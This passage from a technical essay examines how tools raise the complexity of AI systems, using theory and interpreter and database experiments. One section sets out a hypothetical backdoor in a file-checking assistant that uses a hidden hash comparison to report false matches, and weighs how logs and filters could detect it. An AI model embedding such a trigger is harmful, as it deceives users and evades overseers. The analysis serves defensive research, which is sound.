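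A tool multiplies degrees in the same way, and tools for exact computation, even calculators, have high degrees of their own. When a calculator adds two 32-bit numbers, the carry at each position is the majority of two digits and the previous carry. The polynomial for this majority includes the product of all three inputs, so each position adds 2 to the degree, and the last carry has degree 64.

### Parity one step at a time

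A language model can also combine steps without a tool by reading its own earlier text, which makes parity much easier. Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer that computes the parity of a long input in one pass must be brittle, meaning that tiny random changes to its parameters substantially alter its answers. Training therefore has trouble finding such a network. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends only on the new bit and the previous result, however long the input is. In their experiments, the brittleness of one-pass models rose steadily as inputs grew from 4 to 30 bits, but with written steps it stayed low even at about 300 bits.

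*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a related result about training a one-layer transformer. Without examples of the intermediate parities, any finite-precision gradient-based method needs many updates. If the training data include those parities and the trainer supplies the correct earlier steps, one update is enough.

Each step in the running parity has degree 2, while the final answer for n bits has degree n. The degree rises by only one per step here, because each step multiplies the previous result by one new bit, but a model that writes thousands of tokens can take thousands of steps. Training that favours simple steps therefore doesn't keep the whole calculation simple, and may be what makes a complicated one learnable. However, an inspector can read the running parities in the text.

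### Simple parts, universal systems

If the model can also store results and fetch them later, there is no limit on the complexity of the whole system. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory that stored strings under names. Without changing the model's weights, he used the pair to simulate a universal Turing machine, a very simple device that can run any program if it has enough memory and time.

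The machine has 15 internal states and reads a tape of 0s and 1s. In each cycle, the surrounding software fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the current tape symbol and sends the result to the model. The model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt. A simple pattern-matching program then copies these into memory.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, with the model set to always choose its highest-scoring token, and got the right reply each time. These tests completely verified the learned component in its role, which inspectors almost never achieve. Yet the whole system can run any program, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

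A very simple lookup table could replace the language model, and the system would still be universal. Four bits are enough to record the state and one records the symbol, so the table is a function of five bits, which has degree at most 5. The complexity comes from the program in memory and the loop that keeps running it.

Universality in this sense doesn't mean that a model will use its memory well. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, that small changes to the prompts mattered and that he never got reliable results from "if, then, else" instructions. A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), removes the external memory and relies on an extended form of token-by-token generation. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) finds that even randomly initialised models meet the same conditions, which suggests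 that universality has little to do with training. If untrained networks are universal, universality can't distinguish a dangerous learned component from a safe one.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a design closer to current agents. One transformer decides what to do next, another carries it out, and a memory holds the work so far. Four simple tools check whether to stop, pass material between the parts, update the memory and extract the answer. The tools are the same for every task and run in time proportional to the length of their input. With suitable transformers of constant depth, this agent can carry out any computation.

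A single transformer is more limited. Qiao and colleagues prove that the effect of changing any one token except the last fades as the input gets longer. For a transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, the effect is at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n. With 32 layers, (ln n)³¹ exceeds n until the input reaches about 10⁶⁸ tokens, so an inspector cannot rely on this bound to suppress a short trigger in a document of realistic length. An agent avoids the limit anyway by working on short pieces.

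Another test ran the loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. The tools only retrieved and replaced parts of the expression, while the language model did the arithmetic. Simple tools and repetition extend what a model can compute, and GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.9% in one attempt to 83.4% in the loop. But each extra step is another chance to fail, and failures from truncated or badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90.

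### Memory and degree give different answers

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read their input once and have a fixed amount of internal memory. Without a tool, such a model needs at least 2ⁿ internal states to tell whether two n-bit strings are equal, because it must store all of the first string while it reads the second. With an unlimited tape to read and write on, one small model can compare strings of any length. Some theorems seem to show, however, that modest tools add almost nothing.

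A tool with limited memory adds much less. If the tool reads the input symbol by symbol and has a finite set of commands and replies, a slightly larger model could do the same work internally, using about as many extra bits of memory as the tool has. For example, Zubić and colleagues describe a tool that tracks the input's parity. It has one bit of memory, so it adds about one bit.

The same tool makes the largest possible difference to degree, raising it from 1 for the model to n for the system. A program that hashes a file and compares the result with a stored value also has limited memory. As it reads, it needs only a 256-bit running hash, fewer than 512 bits waiting to fill a block and a 64-bit counter for the length. Under Zubić and colleagues' theorem, it therefore adds fewer than 900 bits. This small increase in memory is not reassuring, because the safety argument depends on degree.

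### A backdoor that needs only one bit

Suppose an attacker trains the file-checking assistant to make one extra call for every request. The call asks whether the SHA-256 hash of the request's last 20 characters equals a value v that the model has memorised. The tool returns t = 1 if it does and t = 0 if it doesn't. The model then gives the answer "match" this score:

score = s(x) + 1000·t

Here x is everything else the model receives, including the result of the genuine file check, and s(x) is a weighted sum. When t is 1, the extra 1,000 points outweigh everything else, and the assistant reports a match for any file.

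The score has degree 1 in what the model receives. A limit on degree doesn't prevent the model from writing the call either, because each bit of the copied phrase has degree 1 and the bits of v, which are the same for every request, have degree 0.

The system as a whole is very different. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-character phrases but 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so the attacker's phrase is almost certainly the only one that hashes to v. In terms of the original request, t is therefore an equality test on 160 bits, so both t and the score have degree 160. Testers who sent random requests would need more than 10⁴⁸ of them to find the backdoor. If the tool hashed a whole file, about one file in 2²⁵⁶ would hash to v, and a function that is non-zero on so few inputs must have degree at least about 256.

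The guarantee about the model still holds, but it assumes that t is 0 or 1 equally often and independently of x. In the running system, the request completely determines t, which is almost always 0. This is the correlated-inputs problem again, except that here the tool creates the correlation.

Testers can recover part of the guarantee by forging the tool's reply. If they set t to 1, the score is again a plain weighted sum of the other inputs, and they can find with a few tests that the model now reports a match every time. They would learn what the model does after each reply, but not which requests produce that reply. They would also need to know which calls are legitimate, because a "yes" from the legitimate file check is supposed to make the model report a match.

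### What a log reveals

The best reply to this example is that ordinary software can now log the backdoor's tool use, because the hash call, the value v and the returned bit all pass through the tool interface as text. In a network without tools, the trigger is somewhere in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some networks no efficient inspector can detect a backdoor.

A limit on degree makes the log more useful. The decision to make the extra call is one of the model's outputs. If that decision has degree at most 10, the model either never makes the call or makes it on at least one in 1,024 random requests, so an attacker can't restrict it to requests that contain the trigger. If the model ever makes the call, a few thousand random requests would almost certainly put it in the log. This guarantee covers only the first call, because later calls can depend on replies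 to earlier ones. It also requires the decision itself to have low degree, not just the scores used to make it.

A reader of the log can see that the model checks for something but may be unable to find out what. Working backwards from v isn't feasible, so the reader has to try phrases one by one. If the phrase consists of 20 random letters and digits, a computer trying a trillion phrases a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ years to try them all. If it consists of four words from a list of 10,000, the same computer would finish in under three hours.

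An operator who reads the log can act without knowing the trigger, by blocking the call, making the tool always reply "no", or raising an alarm if a "yes" arrives after millions of "no"s. The call is hard to recognise as suspicious because legitimate checks look similar. Websites check passwords by comparing hashes with stored values, and the honest file check also compares a hash with 64 random-looking characters. One useful difference is that the value in the honest check appears in the user's request, while v does not. The call is even harder to recognise when the tool is a code interpreter, because a long program can spread the comparison over many innocent-looking lines.

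### Restrictions that would restore a bound

Limiting the system to a fixed list of tools does not by itself limit its degree, since Qiao and colleagues' agent can compute anything with only four fixed tools. Designers could bound the degree by allowing only low-degree tools and a set number of successive steps, because the degree of the whole system could then be no larger than the product of the steps' degrees. But that would exclude hashing, equality tests and even addition of large numbers, which the tools were meant to handle.

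A more modest aim is to keep the log readable by removing the hashing tool and keeping a calculator. An attacker could still have the model treat the trigger phrase as a number, subtract a stored number and react to a result of zero, but the stored number would then be the trigger itself, visible to anyone reading the log. If the calculator accepts very long numbers, the attacker could still hide the trigger. The model could multiply two numbers from the request and compare the result with a stored product of two large secret primes, which nobody knows how to factor efficiently on an ordinary computer. Limiting numbers to 15 digits would prevent this, provided the model can't do longer multiplications piece by piece over many calls. With these restrictions, the model could no longer use the tools to check files or signatures or do arithmetic on large numbers.

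Another option is a filter that forbids stored constants by rejecting any argument that doesn't appear as a continuous passage in the user's request. The call containing v would fail, while the legitimate file check would pass because the user supplies the published value. The degree could still be high, since testing whether two n-bit parts of a request are equal has degree 2n. An attacker could, for instance, use the condition that a request contains both a phrase and its hash, but anyone who read that condition in the log could write a request that meets it, so the attacker would no longer have a secret. The filter would also block conversion factors, search terms that the user didn't type and almost all code that a model writes.

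Allowing only one call doesn't help with the one-bit backdoor, which reaches degree 160 with a single hash comparison, but it does limit long tasks. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models whose memory stays the same size however much they read. With one call, such a model must fail once the number of likely outputs far exceeds the number of its internal states. With unlimited calls to a memory tool, it can learn any task a computer can do, given suitable training examples. In the paper's experiments, a model of this kind trained on sums of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers without error. Training with a single call produced little or no such improvement. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers, because their memory grows with the text. The one-call limit also means little for a code interpreter, because one call can contain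 a whole program with its own loops.

Removing feedback is the only one of these restrictions that restores the bound for everything the model writes. The model would write its calls and its message without receiving a result, and conventional software would insert the result afterwards. For the file check, the model would choose the tool, copy the published value and write one sentence for each outcome, and the software would display the sentence that applied. Since the model's text would depend only on the request, a limit on its degree would cover all of it. The attacker's extra check and the false message to display if it succeeded could still appear in that text, but inspectors would find both in the plans for ordinary requests. If the plan included code, they would have to read the code too. Karpas and colleagues' calculator system for word problems was close to this design.

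Without feedback, the model couldn't read a search result, correct a program after an error message or choose its next step based on the last one. Most of what current agents do depends on feedback. As a compromise, designers could give the model a few bits, such as a code for the type of error. Ten bits of feedback allow 1,024 possible combinations of replies, and testers could fake each in turn. For a model of degree 10, each combination would take about 4,700 tests, for a total of about 4.8 million.

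## Experiments that compare models with and without a code interpreter

A code interpreter runs the programs a model writes. Researchers measure its value by giving the same problems to a model with an interpreter and a model without one. The problems are nearly always in mathematics, where ordinary software can check the final answer. The results are the best available evidence on how much ability a hybrid design keeps when an external tool does the exact steps instead of the learned component.

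### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

The method goes back to program-aided language models (PAL), which Luyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023. The model reads a word problem and writes a short program, and an interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For a problem in which there are 237 apples and someone brings 321 more, the program only has to add the two numbers.

This division lets researchers test setup and calculation separately. Replacing 237 and 321 with seven-digit numbers makes the problem harder to calculate but no harder to set up. If a model's accuracy then drops only when it works without the interpreter, it can set the problem up but can't do the sum. To test setup, researchers can complicate the wording without changing the sum.

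On GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark Zhang cites, models' accuracy varied noticeably when only the numbers in a problem changed, and it fell by up to 65% when the problem contained an extra clause that didn't affect the answer. An interpreter can help with the numbers, but if a model puts the irrelevant clause into its program, the answer will be wrong even though the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly.

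*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested calculation with a task that needs almost no setting up. Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, checked whether sums of three to ten three-digit numbers were right. Each length had 500 correct sums and 500 with answers that were wrong by at most 5%. When the models reasoned in words, the smaller one did much worse as the sums got longer, while the larger one stayed steady. Most of the smaller model's decline disappeared when it wrote a script to check the sum instead, because it only had to copy the numbers correctly into a line of code.

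Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a tool might let a model be smaller. Suppose a model has to learn from examples to judge whether a + b = c, where a and b are below some limit M. There are roughly 2M³ possible combinations of a, b and c, or about two billion when M is 1,000. Using an earlier theorem about memorisation, they argue that a nearly optimal learner must store information in proportion to M³, but needs to store none if it has a tool that checks sums.

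However, the argument treats addition as a table of unrelated facts, whereas a model that learned to carry digits would need only a short rule. Kang and colleagues describe the analysis as idealised. It also measures stored information rather than degree. At most, it shows that a model with a tool could do without the table, but training might still store the table in the model.

### Small models that check their own answers

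T1 applies the same idea to whole solutions. A small model writes 64 solutions to a problem. For each solution, the model also writes four programs that print whether the solution is right, and the system discards any solution that none of its programs marks as right. Another fine-tuned copy of the model scores the remaining solutions. The system then adds up the scores for each final answer and picks the one with the highest total.

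On 500 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, the checker based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model judged 80.9% of solutions correctly without the programs and 87.0% with them. The programs mainly caught wrong solutions, which raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 61.5% to 76.7%. But they also rejected some correct solutions, which no later step can recover, so the share of correct solutions that the checker accepted fell from 77.6% to 74.3%.

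Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter model with T1 beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the smaller model had up to 64 tries at each problem and the larger one had only one. In another test, they kept the 64 solutions and changed only the checker. A 1-billion-parameter checker with programs still did better than an 8-billion-parameter checker without them.

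The programs helped in algebra, number theory and probability, and on problems of medium difficulty. Results got worse in geometry and at the hardest level, probably because the hard part there is deciding what to compute. Using a larger model to write the programs made little difference. The 1-billion-parameter model's programs agreed with those of its teacher, GPT-4o-mini, 77% of the time, compared with 79% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

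In these mathematical tests, the model never receives its programs' output. Conventional software reads the output, "True" or "False", and keeps or discards the solution accordingly. T1's success suggests that a design with almost no feedback to the model can be useful, at least for the narrow task of checking answers.

### Up to 256 attempts at each problem

Lin and Xu proved that a tool enlarges what a model can produce, and they also tested this in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer. During training, the model could write Python programs and read their output.

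They then tested it on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on the 512 hardest Omni-MATH problems that software could mark reliably. For each problem they sampled up to 256 attempts and recorded whether any was right. With many attempts, this measure shows which problems a model can solve at all, even if only rarely.

| Test | Attempts per problem | With interpreter | Text only |
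|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| 512 hard problems | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 512 hard problems | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The model with the interpreter solved slightly more of the 512 hard problems in eight attempts than the model without it solved in 256. Lin and Xu found that 15.4% of the problems (79) became solvable with the interpreter, while 1.8% (nine) stopped being solvable. About 83 problems remained unsolved with or without it.

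Lin and Xu tested whether the gain came entirely from problems that reward brute calculation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1, for abstract problems that computation can't solve, to 5, for direct applications of a textbook algorithm. The gap between the two models was widest on problems rated 4 or above. But even on problems rated 2.5 or below, the model with the interpreter was about 9 percentage points ahead after 256 attempts.

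One explanation is that a program can help with an abstract problem by testing special cases. The marking may also favour this approach, since the software checks only the final answer. A model that guesses the right number from a few small cases gets the same credit as one that proves it.

The two models in this test don't seem to have had equal training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model with the same method, but they present it in a separate comparison of accuracy during training. In the test with up to 256 attempts, they describe the interpreter model as "RL trained" and the text-only model simply as Qwen3 8B. If the labels are accurate, the 15.4% combines the effects of the interpreter and of training on 10,000 problems.

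How much the difference in training matters depends on the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning tends to make text-only models more accurate on the first try, so it could account for part of the 15-point gaps in the table's single-attempt rows. With 256 attempts, the untrained text-only model may be a stronger baseline than a trained one. Lin and Xu cite work by Yue and colleagues in which text-only models improved on their first attempt after such training but fell behind the original models when both had many attempts. Training alone is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap at 256 attempts, but ruling it out would require testing an equally trained text-only model.

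### Separating the interpreter from the training

A cleaner experiment tests both the original model and the trained model, each with and without the interpreter. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four results for BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems. The paper uses two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, that already reasoned well in text.

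| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, after training | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| 30 billion parameters, original | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| 30 billion parameters, after training | 71.0% | 82.5% |

For the smaller model, the interpreter alone lowered the score by 4 points and the training alone raised it by about 4, but the two together raised it by 17. For the larger model, the interpreter alone lowered the score by 8 points, the training alone raised it by 5, and the two together raised it by 16.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the models to use the interpreter and then letting them use it. Judging by these results, unequal training could also explain part of Lin and Xu's single-attempt gaps, but probably not all of them.

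The original models did worse with the interpreter even though they hardly used it. The smaller one made 0.07 calls per problem and the larger one almost none, so bad programs can't explain the drop. Cheng and colleagues think offering a tool disrupts the reasoning of models that learned to work in text. A designer who simply connects an interpreter to such a model could wrongly conclude that interpreters don't help.

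Their training had two stages. The models first imitated solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues chose problems on which this teacher did much better with an interpreter than without, and mixed in some text-only solutions so that the students could still solve problems without one. Early in this stage, the larger student called the interpreter far more often but became less accurate, because it had learned how to make calls but not yet when they were useful. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers to olympiad-level problems, and not interpreter use, which a model could increase with pointless calls.

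Switching the interpreter on and off in the finished models gave these results:

| Test | 4 billion, without | 4 billion, with | 30 billion, without | 30 billion, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025, a Harvard–MIT student contest | 71.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad problems | 61.0% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
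| APEX 2025, very hard olympiad problems | 5.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

The interpreter raised scores on every test, by between about 8 and 17.5 points. The APEX results are the least certain. All the APEX scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each comes from only about 36 attempts, so 16.7% would be six successes.

Even this comparison may slightly overstate the interpreter's benefit, because the models had trained to work with it. Without the interpreter, the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 82.5% before training to 79.2% after. A text-only model with the same amount of further training might have scored higher than either, but Cheng and colleagues don't report one.

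With the interpreter, the 30-billion-parameter model also outscored larger models on BeyondAIME. It scored 82.5%, compared with 71.8% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoning in text and 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, another large open model. The models differ in training as well as size, so these gaps don't measure the interpreter's effect precisely, but they do show that a much smaller model can match larger ones on this kind of task if it has an interpreter and can use it effectively.

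### How much back-and-forth the gains need

Models use code interpreters for more than arithmetic, so a calculator could not fully replace them. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label the main purpose of the code in each successful solution, and exploration was more common than plain arithmetic. For example, the model solving the problem might work out small cases to guess a pattern, or search through many possible arrangements.

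Lin and Xu found similar uses. One of their problems was to count the pairs of m and n, each up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits inside a certain circle. The model used geometry to derive an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs. On another problem, about the roots of cubic polynomials, it tried several sets of coefficients numerically before attempting a proof.

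The polygon program can run without help from the model once started, but trying one case after another requires feedback because the model must read each result before choosing the next case. This difference matters for the safety argument because removing feedback is the restriction that would make a limit on the model's degree cover everything the model writes.

The evidence is mixed on how much this restriction would reduce a model's ability. Lin and Xu's ordinary interpreter model ran code an average of only 1.3 times per problem on AIME 2025. When they changed the training to favour early calls, the average rose to 3.3, and the first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy on the test stayed about the same, however, so a single well-planned program may provide much of the benefit.

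Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for small models. They compared two teacher models with nearly equal scores. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer programs that each started afresh. Cheng and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on 16,000 solutions from each teacher. The copy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions called the interpreter about 29 times per problem, while the other called it about once. The first copy was also more accurate, and its answers were little more than half as long.

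Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the short pieces being simple enough for a small model to write reliably. A long program needs more planning, and one mistake can spoil it. If this pattern holds for other models, hybrid designs face a trade-off, because a smaller learned component may depend more on taking many small steps with feedback between them, which is how simple steps build up a high degree.

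### Calculation and web search

A developer who reports a score "with tools" may have given the model web search as well as an interpreter. Readers then can't tell from the score whether the model gained from exact computation or from looking up facts. This matters because a model that gains only from search may still do all its exact computation internally.

The experiments by Lin and Xu and by Cheng and colleagues used only an interpreter, so their gains can't come from search. Cheng and colleagues also tested their models outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that rely heavily on knowledge, the trained models with the interpreter scored about 4 points higher than the original models without it. On FrontierScience, which involves scientific computation, the gains were 14.5 points for the smaller model and 8.1 for the larger. An interpreter should help more on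 questions that need more calculation, and the smaller model did gain much more on FrontierScience than on GPQA-Diamond. But these comparisons changed both the training and the tool.

Kang and colleagues tried T1 with document retrieval in place of an interpreter. For questions on health, economics and history, the system fetched three Wikipedia passages and the small model checked each solution against them. This generally improved the choice of answers, though less consistently than programs had in mathematics. It worked much better with documents that GPT-4o had written for each question. A search can return an irrelevant passage even for a sensible query, whereas an interpreter always gives the right output for the program it receives, apart from technical faults.

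### The errors that remain

Qiao and colleagues report the most detailed error counts, from an arithmetic test in which GLM4.5-air did every sum itself, either in a single request or step by step.

| Reason for failure, out of 1,300 expressions | Single request | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Output cut off or badly formatted | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical mistake | 341 | 126 |
| Total | 352 | 216 |

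Of the 126 mathematical mistakes in the step-by-step version, 60 were operations done in the wrong order and 66 were wrong sums. A calculator could therefore have prevented at most 66 of the 216 failures, which would have raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The remaining errors all came from choosing the next step or communicating with the software.

The step-by-step version had a larger token budget. It could write up to 512 tokens for each choice and another 512 for each calculation, while the single request had 1,024 tokens for the whole expression. But only 11 single requests failed because of truncation or bad formatting, so running out of tokens can't directly explain most of the failures.

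For expressions with 30 operations, working step by step raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points across three models. For short expressions, it sometimes made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. Any mistake goes into memory, and every later step builds on it.

In this task, designers could also delegate the order of operations, because an ordinary interpreter can evaluate the entire expression. The model would then only have to copy it. This wouldn't work for word problems and geometry, because someone first has to decide what to calculate.

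Cheng and colleagues give an example in which an interpreter made a wrong formulation harder to see. The problem asked how many arrangements are different if rotations and reflections count as the same. The standard method averages a count over all the symmetries, 32 in this case, and the average must be a whole number. The original 30-billion-parameter model got 2,420/32, or 75.625, so it had made a mistake. It then wrote a program that repeated the mistake but dropped the fraction, and answered 75. The trained version calculated the parts with code as it went along and found the correct answer, 88.

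A program can also have a subtler flaw. In Lin and Xu's polygon problem, the program decided whether the equation had a solution by checking whether a curve changed sign between two points, which misses a curve that crosses zero twice between them. The model immediately accepted the program's output, 940. The interpreter ran the program exactly, but the model still had to judge whether the program's test was valid.

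Most of these experiments offered the model only one tool, so they can't show how often a model picks the wrong tool from a list. But models sometimes failed to use the tool they had. On the last problem of AIME 2025, Lin and Xu's ordinary interpreter model made no call in 4 of its 16 attempts. Models can also call the interpreter too often. Early in training, Cheng and colleagues' student model repeated checks it had already done and got stuck in loops until it ran out of space.

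Qiao and colleagues don't separately count cases where a model receives the right result but reports something else. Cheng and colleagues observed a related failure in models trained only on solutions with code. Without the interpreter, these models kept writing programs and made up the output. T1 avoids misreading results in its mathematical tests because conventional software acts on the result directly.

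### Small models are not low-degree models

None of these experiments limited the degree of the learned component. Qwen3, Llama and GLM4.5-air are ordinary language models, so the results show how much a tool adds to a complex model but leave open how well a simple model would perform with the same tool.

The closest evidence concerns models that are simple only in that they have few parameters. In several of Kang and colleagues' tests, the programs helped the smallest model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, more than they helped the larger models. But we can infer little from this about how much a limit on degree would hurt performance.

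The remaining errors give some reason to expect that a limit on degree could hurt performance substantially. When an interpreter does the arithmetic, a model fails mainly by formulating the problem wrongly. These studies didn't measure how many input features have to interact to turn a page of text into a correct program. If the number is large, a limit on degree would weaken the model's ability to formulate problems, which the interpreter can't supply. To find out, researchers would have to train a model under a fixed limit on degree, give it an interpreter, and compare it with an unrestricted model that has the same interpreter and equal training.

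## Experiments that move facts from the weights to a database

In the interpreter experiments, researchers gave a tool to models that had already learned arithmetic, and nothing in the training removed that ability. Some researchers studying factual recall have gone further by training a model from the start to look facts up in a database, and designing the training so that it does little to encourage memorising them. Their experiments test whether delegation can make the learned component itself smaller, which adding a tool to an already trained model can't show.

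### How many parameters a fact needs

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". A model asked where Thierry de Sienne was born can answer from its weights, or write a short database query and copy the result into its answer. The paper later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

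The limit on memorising comes from a counting argument. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings. If any name can go with any value, every possible database needs its own setting, so the parameters must contain at least as many bits as it takes to write the database down. In the experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which is about 31 bits per person, or 8 bits per fact. With 16-bit parameters, the theorem's minimum is about half a parameter per fact. Houliston and colleagues also cite measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li that put the practical capacity of language models near 2 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a model would need about four parameters per fact.

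A model that writes queries escapes this limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with eight layers can query a database about any number of people. Its size depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of names or values. It works as follows:

1. The network compares the opening words of the question with a stored template for each attribute, one token at a time. Each matching token adds a fraction, so that a complete match adds up to exactly 1, while each mismatch subtracts 2.
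2. A total of exactly 1 raises a flag for that attribute, and the model writes the start of the query ("FIND birthplace").
3. The network works out where the name starts and stops in the question and copies it into the query.
4. When the database replies, the model copies the name and the value into its answer.

The proof assumes unambiguous templates and names below some maximum length. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

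### When models stop memorising

Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, looking for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of the facts in a database of each size. Models that had to memorise the facts needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact, so they stored roughly one bit per parameter. When the researchers made relatives share birthplaces, addresses and occupations, smaller models were enough because the facts followed a pattern. For models with a database, the required size grew at first and then levelled off at about 1,000 facts.

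Houliston and colleagues tested the models on new databases full of unfamiliar people. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts had memorised their training examples, and they did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, even though they could query the database. Only models trained on more facts learned the general rule for writing a query. A designer therefore can't assume that a model with a tool will rely on the tool. If training covers only a few hundred distinct cases, the model may memorise them instead.

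Houliston and colleagues also taught between 500 and 50,000 invented facts to pretrained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They tracked the models' general ability with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Memorising the facts lowered the scores, especially in small models with many facts to learn, and even the larger models' scores fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Memorising also shifted the models' word choices on ordinary prompts. Learning to query the database left both the scores and the word choices nearly unchanged, and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts. However, this training was slightly unstable and worked best if it stopped early.

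This helps a company that wants to add a database to its product, but it supports the safety argument less, because a model that changes so little also keeps everything it had memorised.

### Pretraining a model to look facts up

Keeping facts out of the weights requires changing the original training. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) do this in four steps.

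1. **Mark the facts.** GPT-4o marks facts in 1,000 documents. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then helps to filter out the worst 10% of the marks, and a second copy learns from the rest and marks the whole training corpus. Each mark is a lookup with an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769".
2. **Build the database.** The corpus is about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the marks yield 54.6 million of these triplets.
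3. **Train the model.** In the training text, the lookup and its result come just before the fact they supply. Ordinary training penalises a model for every token it predicts badly, but here the returned value carries no penalty. The date in the sentence itself still counts, but the model can copy it from the lookup result it has just read.
4. **Run it.** Lookups follow the same loop as Toolformer's calls, with the database as the tool.

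Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 million to 382 million parameters, and compared each with a standard model trained on the same text without lookups. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With real lookups, perplexity fell from 14.1 to 11.8 in the smallest model and from 7.7 to 6.3 in the largest. Some of this gain is automatic, since a date is easy to predict right after reading it, but only if the model's query finds the right entry. Perplexity also fell when the calculation included the words of the queries.

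The gains in factual accuracy were larger. FactScore is the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete a factual statement, and PopQA consists of questions about little-known people and things.

| Test | Standard, 382 million parameters | With lookups, 382 million | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
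| T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| PopQA | 22.7% | 50.8% | 29.2% |

The model with lookups came close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and easily beat it on the third. The tests favour the lookup model somewhat, because they cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, the source of its database. On five tests of general language understanding, the lookup model did about as well as the standard model. Zhao and colleagues also tried marking only some of the facts, and found that perplexity and FactScore improved as they moved more facts to the database.

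### Whether the facts have left the weights

Switching off the database tests how much knowledge remains in the model's weights. FactScore fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, and Zhao and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the knowledge had moved to the database. A more informative comparison is with the standard model, which scored only 14.0%. Its weights held few of these facts in the first place, so this test can hardly show whether the new training kept any out. T-REx gives clearer evidence. Without the database, the model still completed 38.5% of the statements correctly, well below the standard model's 52.0%. Some correct answers may have come from the wording, as a name can suggest a nationality, and others from training passages where the marking missed a fact. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

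They also tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to look up the answers, then deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. In a statistical test, the result did not differ significantly from a model that had not been trained on the deleted facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. NPO, a leading method that retrains the weights to remove information, made the model less useful overall.

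Deletion worked because the facts were hardly in the weights to begin with. During training, the model stayed bad at predicting the returned values, which a model with ordinary training quickly learned. But the invented authors appear only in the benchmark, while a real person's birthplace may appear in hundreds of documents in different words, and the model can learn it from any passage the annotator missed.

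### Queries that people can't read

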